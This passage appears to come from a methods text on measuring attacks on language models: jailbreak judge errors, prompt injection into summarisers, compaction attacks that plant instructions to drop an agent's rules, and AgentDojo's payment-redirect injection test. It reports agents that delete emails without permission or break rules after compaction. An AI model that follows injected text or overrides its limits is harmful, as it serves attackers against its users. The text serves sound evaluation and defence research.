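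The outlier is sometimes a judge other than the refusal-phrase one. A third judge, a trained classifier, counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check any of the three judges against independent human labels, so their results show how much the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong.

The same judge can give very different results depending on the text it receives. Hong and colleagues took the saved outputs of the attack with four assistants and scored them twice with the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge that takes a description of the harmful behaviour as input along with the output. The classifier marked 83% to 94% of the outputs as harmful when the description was the full attack prompt, and 3% to 18% when it was the original request.

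Either version could be wrong. A judge that reads the attack prompt may count harmful text in the prompt against the answer, while one that reads only the original request may miss an answer to the disguised request. Hong and colleagues' main judge, which sees only the output, gave rates between 27% and 61%. They had no human labels to show which version was more accurate.

The attack success rate also depends on the cut-off for counting a response as a success. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses for harm from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more as successes and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5.

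### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once an evaluator has fixed a definition and has labels that follow it, the judge's errors become measurable. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. A share a of responses really succeed, and the judge counts TPR of them. The other 1 − a really fail, and the judge counts FPR of those. The expected attack success rate is therefore

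expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% reports a success rate of 12%. The corrected rate is (12 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 2.5%. Of the 12 percentage points, 2.25 come from real successes and 9.75 from false positives. About four fifths of the reported successes are false, even though the judge is right 90% of the time, because real successes are so rare.

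Wan and colleagues' data show how this works with real judges. They ran the GCG attack on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and one researcher labelled all 1,040 responses. By those labels, 48 responses (4.6%) were harmful and 992 were not. The table gives results for six of the eight judges they compared, with rates calculated from their counts.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | False alarms | TPR | FPR | Reported success rate |
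|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, harm rated 1 to 5 | 16 | 16 | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

The refusal-phrase judge wrongly counted fewer than 3% of the harmless responses as successes, but these made up 27 of the 68 successes it reported. GPT-4o's ratings gave exactly the right overall rate because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms canceled out, but a third of the successes it reported were false. A judge can therefore match the human success rate and still be unreliable on individual responses. The human labels came from one person applying one definition, and another annotator would probably have changed some of these figures.

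When real successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. In the example with an observed rate of 12%, a true FPR of 8% instead of 10% would raise the corrected rate from 2.5% to 4.9%, and an FPR of 12% would lower it to zero. An evaluator who estimates the FPR from 100 labelled responses can't distinguish these possibilities. The formula is also unreliable when the judge is close to guessing, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero.

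### Error rates differ between models

The correction also requires error rates that apply to the system being tested. In Wan and colleagues' results, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. Its labels put the success rate for Llama 3 at 1.9%, compared with 5.0% by the human labels. Correcting the 1.9% figure with the classifier's error rates on Llama 2 would give 0.9%, which is even further from the human rate.

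Such differences can change which model looks safer. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed almost no difference between the models. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

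A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look easier to jailbreak than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, the reported success rate will average 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the second system, its reported success rate will average 46%.

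One published attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### When subtracting the clean rate fails

Subtracting the clean rate might seem to remove the judge's errors, since false alarms occur in both conditions. Let a0 be the true success rate of plain requests and a1 the true rate under attack. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both conditions, the false alarms partly cancel and

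reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × (a1 − a0).

An attack that does nothing will then show no difference on average, but a real effect will look smaller than it is. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, an attack that raises the true rate from 2.5% to 22.5% raises the reported rate from 12% to 28%, an increase of 16 points instead of 20.

If the attack changes the judge's error rates, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose the true rate stays at 2.5%, but the attack makes the model produce garbled answers and the judge's false positive rate rises from 10% to 25%. The reported rate then rises from 12% to about 27%, so the useless attack appears to add nearly 15 points, almost as much as the effective one.

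Scoring errors seem to have inflated the results of Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack. Their refusal-phrase judge counted 19 of 150 plain requests as successes, and subtracting those still leaves the attack with 125 extra successes. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, 12 plain requests and only four translated ones counted as successes. By that measure, the attack did worse than the plain requests, even though it had four tries per request and they had one.

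Testers should measure the judge's errors separately for clean and attacked responses, and for each model and attack they compare. A few hundred human labels spread across these groups will usually help more than a larger set from one group.

A lower success rate under attack can also be real, because rewriting a request can make it too hard for the model to understand. Hong and colleagues ran 16 attacks on five open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 36.0% of plain requests and 36.8% of attacked ones. These rates were close because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Of all requests, 21.2% got a harmful answer only when attacked, and 20.3% got one only in plain form. These are the jailbreak equivalents of harmed and rescued cases, and the rescued ones partly reflect models that failed to decode the attack. A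 more capable model might understand the same prompts and answer them.

### False alarms over many tries

Extra attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts a failed attempt as a success with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate (f) of 1% would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if no response was harmful.

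The correction formula therefore needs error rates for the whole procedure. In this example, an evaluator who corrected the 39.5% using the single-response FPR of 1% would conclude that more than a third of the requests had really succeeded. The whole procedure's FPR is 39.5%, and using it brings the corrected rate to zero.

The problem is worst for attacks that make very many tries per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes Best-of-N, an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request. With 10,000 tries, a judge with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly count about 63% of requests as successes.

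To measure real error rates, the study collected outputs from four open models under five conditions, one of which was plain requests. It kept only the outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) The labelling rule favoured attackers, since code that wouldn't run still counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply.

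Four other judges then scored a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Their average accuracy was only a little above the 50% that guessing would achieve. The sample was difficult because the first judge had already removed nearly all the obvious refusals, which are easy for any judge to score. In Wan and colleagues' test, which kept the refusals, all eight judges labeled 918 of the 1,040 responses as failures, though some of those shared labels may have been wrong. But the flagged outputs are the ones counted in a published success rate, so poor accuracy on them matters even if the judge is right about most responses.

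The study corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. In the earlier example, precision is 2.25/12, or about 19%, so the corrected rate would be 2.25%, slightly below the true rate of 2.5%.

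Having several judges vote doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request rather than stopping at the first. If a fifth of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that the attack worked at least once rises from 20% with one flagged response to 89% with ten. The extra responses help establish whether the model is vulnerable, but they are also extra tries, so the baseline needs the same number of tries.

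Nearly all the judges in these tests are old or small. The HarmBench classifier, for example, is built on Llama 2 13B. Current models may judge much better, but an evaluator can't know that without checking them against human labels.

### Requests that were never harmful

Even a perfect judge of compliance gives a misleading jailbreak rate if the requests are harmless. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues resampled were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies. In the original comparison, plain requests already succeeded at rates from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, the rate was between 0.8 and 0.94.

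Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that a model could properly answer many of them, including one for "tips for successfully using adult dating apps". Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material. The original comparison had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks defeated OpenAI's policy.

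Comparisons between categories are unreliable for the same reason. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about crime are severe, a higher success rate for adult content may reflect the milder requests rather than a weakness in the model.

Subtracting the clean rate, which is the success rate without an attack, removes some of the distortion. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are harmless and the model always answers them. It refuses the other 60 when a user asks plainly, but an attack succeeds on 15 of those. The reported success rate is 55%, and subtracting the 40% clean rate leaves 15 points. But the attack worked on 15 of the 60 requests the model would otherwise refuse, or 25%, so the raw rate is too high and the difference is too low. Removing the harmless requests before the test gives the right figure.

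If questions about dating apps and other harmless subjects stay in the test, a developer could also lower the attack's reported success rate by 40 points just by training the model to refuse them, without making it any better at resisting the attack.

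## Summaries and compressed agent histories

Judging a summary is harder than judging whether a model complied with a jailbreak request, because every summary leaves out most of its source and one document can have many good summaries.

### Errors in ordinary summaries

Suppose a contract makes payment due on 30 June. Leaving the date out of a summary is an omission, giving it as 30 July is a distortion, and mentioning a late fee when the contract has none is an invention. A checker can find distortions and inventions by checking each statement in the summary against the source. An omission leaves no statement to check, so the checker has to start from the source and decide which facts mattered. Models used as judges tend to miss omissions, a weakness that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls "omission blindness".

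Omissions can be very common even when no attacker is involved. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a search tool listed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed them independently. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

The measured rate depends on how the evaluator searches. When a pipeline built on GPT-5-mini proposed ten omissions for each of the same summaries, both clinicians confirmed an omission in only 12 of the 25 (48%). An evaluator who used the weaker search on clean runs and the stronger one on attacked runs could measure a 48-point effect even if the summaries were identical. The clinicians also disagreed, as at least one accepted 141 of the first tool's 250 proposed omissions but both accepted only 71.

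"Contains a meaningful omission" is a poor definition of failure for an attack test because the baseline failure rate is already 96%, so an attack could add at most four percentage points. It is better to choose the decisive facts in advance, as the evaluator of the invented summariser did, and check every summary for each one.

A missing fact is hard to attribute to an attack if an acceptable summary could also leave it out. If a summariser mentions a contract's renewal clause in only half of its clean summaries, one attacked summary without the clause is almost no evidence of an effect. But if nine of ten clean summaries mention the clause and only one of ten attacked summaries does, the attack is the likely cause. Detecting this difference requires more than one summary per condition.

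### Weighing damage against changed meaning

An attack can change what the correct output is, as with the supplier's clause that moves a payment deadline. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an attack on a system that turns one text into another should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. Without this criterion, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as a successful attack on a translator that translated both sentences correctly.

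The criterion uses two similarity scores between 0 and 1. Source similarity compares the original input with the attacked one. Target similarity compares the system's output with a reference output, such as a human translation. The damage is the relative drop in target similarity:

damage = (clean target similarity − attacked target similarity) / clean target similarity.

If the attacked output scores as well as the clean one or better, the damage is zero. The attack's success is then

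success = source similarity + damage.

Success exceeds 1 exactly when the damage exceeds 1 − source similarity, meaning the attack removed more meaning from the output than from the input.

Michel and colleagues tested attacks that replace words in sentences to be translated. They measured similarity by the overlap of short character sequences, a measure that matched human ratings better than two more common ones. The table gives average results for one French-to-English model, and success is calculated from the other two columns.

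| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Words the model represents as similar | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack did the most damage, but it also changed the input most. In one example, it replaced the French for "why" with a word meaning "building", so no translator could have recovered the question. Swapping letters did nearly as much damage and left sentences that a person could still read. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, reports that other researchers have since adapted the framework to tasks such as semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal representations.

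The criterion can misclassify summaries. The supplier's clause barely changes the character overlap between two versions of a ten-page contract, so source similarity stays close to 1 and the criterion would count an accurate summary as damaged. So a person, or a judge that looks specifically for changed facts, has to compare the inputs instead.

Random variation causes another problem, because the formula counts falls in quality but ignores gains. Suppose a summariser's output scores 0.5 or 0.4 against the reference with equal probability, and an "attack" changes nothing. In a quarter of pairs, the clean summary scores 0.5 and the attacked one 0.4, which counts as 20% damage. Damage is zero in all other pairs, including the quarter in which the attacked summary is better. Average damage is therefore 5%, which puts average success at 1.05, above the threshold. Allowing negative damage would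 bring average damage much closer to zero. Alternatively, the evaluator can measure the damage between two clean runs and use that as the noise floor.

### Injected text in documents

Most recent tests of attacks on summarisers use prompt injection in which the attacker chooses the outcome. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text hidden in long email threads could put an attacker's link into the summary, and used clean threads as a control. On five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the link appeared in 0% to 3% of clean summaries and 20% to 83% of attacked ones, depending on the model and the attack. The attacker's link should not appear in a summary of a clean thread, so the few clean "successes" may be scoring errors.

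The clean rate makes little difference to those results, but it matters more in the same benchmark's code-review task, where the attacker wants the model to approve a change. Without an attack, the models approved 9% to 13% of changes, and some of those may have deserved approval.

The link rate doesn't measure damage to the rest of the summary, which may cover the emails well or badly whether or not it contains the link. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) score the attacker's success and the quality of the user's task separately, and include runs without an attack. Their tests cover summaries of government reports and news articles. They also note that an injection becomes disinformation when the attacker's goal matches the user's task. In summarisation, this could be a false statement planted in an article. Better resistance to injected instructions wouldn't help, because an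 accurate summary would repeat the statement.

A study can include clean documents and still lack the comparison needed to separate adversarial harm from baseline failure. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) had models summarise clean and injected versions of about 140 web pages. Manual inspection found that hidden instructions succeeded on 41 of 140 pages with Llama 4 Scout and 22 with Gemma 9B. One instruction made the summary sound like a pirate, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it is safe to assume that the rate of that outcome on clean pages is near zero.

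Verma and Yadav also measured how similar the clean and injected summaries were, and they attribute the differences to the attacks. But they have no second summary of each clean page to show how much summaries vary without an attack. Their figures suggest that this ordinary variation explains much of the difference. Gemma followed about half as many hidden instructions as Llama, yet the average similarity in meaning was almost the same for both models, at 0.69 and 0.70. If the attacks had caused most of the differences, Gemma's clean and injected summaries should have been noticeably more similar than Llama's.

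### When an agent summarises its own history

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for hours fills this window with messages, tool results and its own reasoning. Context compaction replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the same model. Agent software typically does this when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

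Compaction loses information, and an omission can change what the agent does next. If a user has told an agent not to email anyone outside the company and the summary leaves this out, the agent may go on to send an external email.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this on nine tasks with seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B. In each session, the agent receives a rule, works through many harmless turns, and then gets a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. Five of the rules are "soft" company policies, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four are "hard" safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not deleting a production database.

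Two attacks try to remove the rule during compaction. One adds bulk text that competes with the rule for space in the summary, and the other plants an instruction for the summariser to omit the rule. Each model ran each task three times per condition, which gives 27 runs per cell. The table shows the percentage of runs that broke the rule.

| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen | Kimi | Claude | GPT | Gemini | All |
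|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37 | 44 | 48 | 48 | 33 | 56 | 63 | 47 |
| Rule visible, no compaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary compaction | 59 | 0 | 30 | 59 | 19 | 41 | 4 | 30 |
| Bulk-text attack | 48 | 7 | 26 | 44 | 0 | 37 | 19 | 26 |
| Planted instruction | 59 | 22 | 33 | 41 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 28 |

Compaction alone leads to violations 30% of the time, and the attacks add nothing overall to that rate. They seem to add 26 and 28 points when compared with runs in which the rule stayed visible, but the attacked runs also include a compaction. With 189 runs per condition, the data are consistent with the planted instruction doing anything from lowering the rate by 12 points to raising it by 6.

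Agents that were never given the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. The rule lowered this rate to 0%, but compaction raised it back to 30%, undoing nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek took the forbidden action more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs, or 59%) than when it never had the rule (10 of 27, or 37%). Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while discarding the rule. That is possible, but with so few runs the difference could also be due to chance.

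### Models that move in opposite directions

The overall average may hide real effects on particular models. With the planted instruction, GLM's violation rate rose from 0% to 22% (six more violations, p ≈ 0.02). With bulk text, Gemini's rose from 4% to 19% (four more, p ≈ 0.19). Claude's fell from 19% to 0% under each attack (five fewer, p ≈ 0.05). These p-values come from an exact test that treats the runs as independent. The table allows 14 such comparisons, so one or two differences of this size could appear by chance. The GLM result is the most convincing, and a later experiment supports it.

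Ordinary compaction can also be the wrong baseline for the bulk-text attack. In real use, agents compact their history when it gets too long, so an attacker who adds enough text can trigger a compaction that would not otherwise happen. Chen's test always compacts the history, so comparing the two compacted conditions misses this effect. Suppose a share c of sessions would reach compaction without the attacker. At the pooled rates, the clean violation rate is 30% × c, and the attack adds 26 − 30c percentage points. If every session would reach compaction anyway, the attack lowers the rate by 4 points. If half would, it adds 11 points, and if none would, it adds 26.

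### The rise from 0% to 65%

The abstract of *Governance Decay* highlights an optimised attack that raised violations from 0% to 65% on one model, Claude. The 0% is Claude's rate under the original planted instruction, so both figures come from attacked runs. The increase measures how much more effective the optimised attack is than the original.

The closest clean figures come from another experiment in the same paper, which used the same three models and the five soft tasks. Each model summarised a history and then continued from its own summary.

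| Condition, soft tasks only | DeepSeek | GLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compaction | 93% | 7% | 47% |
| Bulk document, no planted instruction | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Original planted instruction | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Best instruction found for each model | 100% | 85% | 65% |
| Best instruction minus ordinary compaction | 7 points | 78 points | 18 points |

On this comparison, the optimised attack adds about 18 points on Claude instead of 65. The original instruction seems to have protected Claude, perhaps by highlighting the rule, so the headline increase of 65 points starts from an unusually low rate. The optimised attack adds 78 points on GLM, which makes GLM a much better example than Claude of harm from the attacker.

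The clean figures are rough because each comes from only 15 runs in a separate experiment. The attacked rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs each. With so few runs, Claude's 18-point increase could easily be due to chance, unlike GLM's.

Chen also tried six strategies and reported the best one for each model. If six useless strategies each had a true violation rate of 47%, the best observed rate would average about 61% with 20 runs each. Claude's results varied far more than chance would explain, with several strategies at or near zero, so the strategies clearly had different effects. But the best strategy's 65% rate is still probably too high, because the same runs were used to select the strategy and measure its rate.

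Testing the bulk document without an instruction separates the document's effect from the instruction's. GLM's rate rose from 7% to 40% with the document alone and to 85% with the best instruction. Adding the document therefore accounted for about 33 points of the 78-point increase, although a harmless document of the same length might have had a similar effect.

### The missing rule and who wrote the summary

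Across 405 compacted histories from five models, with and without attacks, agents broke the rule in 38% of the cases where a model-based judge found that the summary had omitted it, and in none of the cases where the summary kept it. This comparison alone doesn't show that the omission caused the violations, because the sessions where the rule was omitted may also have been harder in other ways.

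Chen edited a summary to test whether omitting the rule caused the violations. GLM never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted history where the rule was visible. When it received a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to 0%. Since only the rule changed, its absence explains the violations in this test.

Chen tested every combination of three models as summariser and agent, running each combination 15 times, to find out whether the summariser or the agent mattered more. This is a factorial test like the one described earlier for pipelines.

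| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it wrote its own summaries, but it broke the rule in 53% of runs when either of the other models wrote them. A test of GLM's complete system would therefore mislead readers about how the agent behaves when a rule is missing.

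The summariser affected the violation rate more than the agent did overall, but replacing the agent could also prevent many violations. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent therefore goes further than the table supports.

### Fixing the baseline first

To fix compaction itself, Chen tested "pinning", in which the software keeps the rule outside the summary and puts it back after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% on all seven models, with and without the original attacks. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history, so they weren't avoiding violations by refusing everything.

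Pinning makes it easier to see the effect of a further attack. In a separate test of 60 runs per condition, a forged message that claimed an operator's authority to cancel the rule raised the violation rate from 0% to 17%. Because the baseline rate was zero, nearly all of those violations are attributable to the attacker.

The baseline also depends on how the software summarises an agent's history. As Chen reduced the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the rule's survival rate fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. GLM never broke the rule with the main test's summariser, but it did so in 70% of 20 runs with the summariser from LangMem, a software library for agent memory. An attack that leads to violations 22% of the time on GLM might therefore look dangerous against the first baseline but harmless against the second, so evaluators need to measure the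 violation rate without an attack on the software they plan to use.

### How often ordinary compaction loses instructions

Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions between real users and agents. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then used a model-based check to test whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept about 81% of the constraints, or 75% when a judge model from a different family did the check. The summaries lost only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change.

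Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a much lower average of 17%. They mostly tested smaller open models and placed one instruction in a history of about 100,000 tokens. In two of their three settings, that history consisted of unrelated conversations joined together. On one dataset, the best results were around 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. A long but harmless document could therefore cause a rule to be lost much as a bulk-text attack does, so an attack test should include such a document as an inert-text control.

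Neither figure is a violation rate. An agent can obey a forgotten rule by chance or because it would have behaved that way anyway. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance with no rule) / (compliance with the rule restored − compliance with no rule).

Effective retention is 1 when compaction preserves the rule's whole effect and 0 when it preserves none. In Chen's pooled results, compliance was 53% with no rule, 70% after compaction and 100% with the rule pinned. Effective retention was therefore (70 − 53)/(100 − 53), or 36%.

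Repeating a rule after compaction doesn't always restore an agent's earlier behavior. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. It deleted none in 100 sessions before its history was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message telling it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. When the message also repeated the rule, it still deleted emails in 13. In one session, the summary had not only omitted the rule but also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may explain why repeating the rule sometimes failed.

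The zero rate before compaction is also an imperfect clean rate, because the agent had not yet received the message to continue. A better control would send the same message to an agent that still had the full history.

Compaction can lose rules without lowering task scores. Salle and colleagues gave agents software tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original program. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. For the two models that compacted often and had context windows of about a million tokens, changing how often they compacted made little difference to task scores. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Cheating did occur, but it began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

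### When the evaluator removes the rules

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when their compacted history omits their limits. They placed five models in simulated workplaces where the agent could complete a legitimate task safely but could also take a forbidden action. No attacker was present. Agents took the forbidden action in 0% of runs with the full history, 0% with a compacted history that kept the limits, and 87% with a compacted history that left them out.

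In the middle condition, shortening the history while keeping the limits in it did little or no harm. That condition had 100 runs, so a true violation rate of up to about 4% is still possible.

The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% does not estimate how often ordinary compaction causes violations. It also covers only the four workplaces, out of ten, with the highest violation rates in an earlier test, and it reuses the runs from that test. Using the same runs to select workplaces and to measure violations makes the result look more extreme, as it does when attacks are chosen for their success. The rate across all ten workplaces was 62%.

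Suppose compaction drops a limit 37% of the time, as in the real coding sessions, and an agent without the limit takes a forbidden action 62% of the time when one is available. Multiplying these rates gives a violation in about 23% of sessions where a forbidden action is available. The rates come from different systems, so this figure is only a rough illustration, but it is far below 87%.

### Continuing from the same state

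Comparing complete runs makes it hard to tell which compaction did the damage, because an agent may compact its history many times in a run, and its behavior may also vary for other reasons. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restored a simulated set of apps to its exact state at each compaction. They let the agent continue from that state several times with the history it had before compaction and several times with the new summary.

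Across 590 compactions, the summary led to 10.8 more blocked or failed first-step actions per 100 continuations. Agents also repeated more of their earlier actions. Min and colleagues argue that forgotten facts don't fully explain these results, because agents could look up lost information again in the apps. A summary can retain what happened but make it harder for the agent to tell what it has finished and what to do next.

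Compaction also made results less consistent. As the space for history shrank, the share of tasks the agent solved in both of two runs fell faster than the share it solved at least once. An evaluator testing an attack on an agent that compacts its history should therefore expect more baseline variation between runs than with the same agent without compaction.

A failed run doesn't show that its compactions were harmful. In a follow-up reported in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 197 compactions by continuing the run nine times from the history before compaction and nine times from the history after it. Of the 67 compactions in runs that eventually failed, 43 made no difference to the success rate, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. In runs that eventually succeeded, 27 of 130 compactions lowered the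 success rate. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but 11 of the 197 compactions lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

Neither of these studies includes an attacker, but evaluators could use the same method to test an attack. They could restore a history that contains planted text, make several summaries with that text and several with harmless text in its place, and let the agent continue from each summary. They should also let the agent continue from both uncompacted histories to see whether the attack works through the summary, as in the earlier test that bypasses the summariser. If the attack does work that way, pinning the rule may stop it.

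## Tool-using agents

Agents act on the world by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email or move money. A lost rule or a planted instruction does damage through these calls. An attack can make an agent serve the attacker, fail its user, or both, so a test should check for each separately.

### An injection test step by step

AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines user tasks with attacker goals. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker wants money sent to another account. A test of that pair runs as follows:

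1. The test software sets up a simulated bank that holds the user's account and the bill.
2. It inserts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write and the agent has to read, such as the bill itself.
3. The agent receives the user's request and calls a tool to open the bill. The tool returns the bill with the attacker's text in it.
4. The agent calls more tools, such as the one that makes payments, until it gives a final answer.
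5. One program checks whether the agent paid the bill correctly. Another checks whether money went to the attacker.

Both checks are ordinary code that inspects the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The benchmark reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present, or 1 − p0. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects, or 1 − p1. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. If the agent pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker, the case counts as a successful targeted attack and lowers utility under attack.

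Benign utility and utility under attack weight tasks differently. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks but 629 attacked cases, because it pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. Each banking task appears in nine attacked cases and each Slack task in five. Banking makes up 16.5% of the clean tasks but 22.9% of the attacked cases. If an agent solved 90% of banking tasks and 60% of the rest, its benign utility would be 64.9%, while its utility under an attack that had no effect would be 66.9%. Evaluators can remove this 2-point difference by weighting each clean result by the number of attacked cases that use the same task.

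### When a weak agent looks safe

Among the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weak models often follow the injected instruction but then fail to carry it out. The targeted success rate combines the two steps:

targeted success rate = share of runs that follow the injection × share of those that achieve the goal.

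Suppose a strong agent follows 30% of injections and achieves the attacker's goal in 90% of those runs, while a weak agent follows 60% and achieves it in 20%. The attack success rates are 27% and 12%, so the weak agent looks less than half as vulnerable, although it follows injections twice as often. Putting a better model in the weak agent's system could turn its failed attempts into real harm.

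Several benchmarks try to separate a model's obedience to an attacker from its ability to do the attacker's task. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses the ordinary-request control described earlier, giving the model the attacker's task directly. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that gives the model a single poisoned tool result, calculates its success rate both over all outputs and over valid outputs only. If 40 of 100 outputs are too garbled to use and 15 of the other 60 follow the attacker's instructions, the rates are 15% and 25%. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, counts runs in which the agent starts to follow the attacker separately from runs in which it completes the attacker's goal.

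Dividing the attack success rate by the agent's success rate on plain requests can estimate how often it follows injections. For the weak agent above, 12% divided by 20% gives the correct rate, 60%. This assumes that the agent follows injections equally often whether their goals are easy or hard. If it mainly follows those with easy goals, the estimate is too high. WASP avoids this assumption by counting the runs in which the agent starts to follow the attacker.

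If an agent can't use tools, its attack success rate doesn't measure its security. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) first gave each model ten trivial tool tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls, so Shaw calls its security unmeasurable. An agent that answered every request with a clarifying question and then stopped would also have a 0% attack success rate, even if it could use its tools well.

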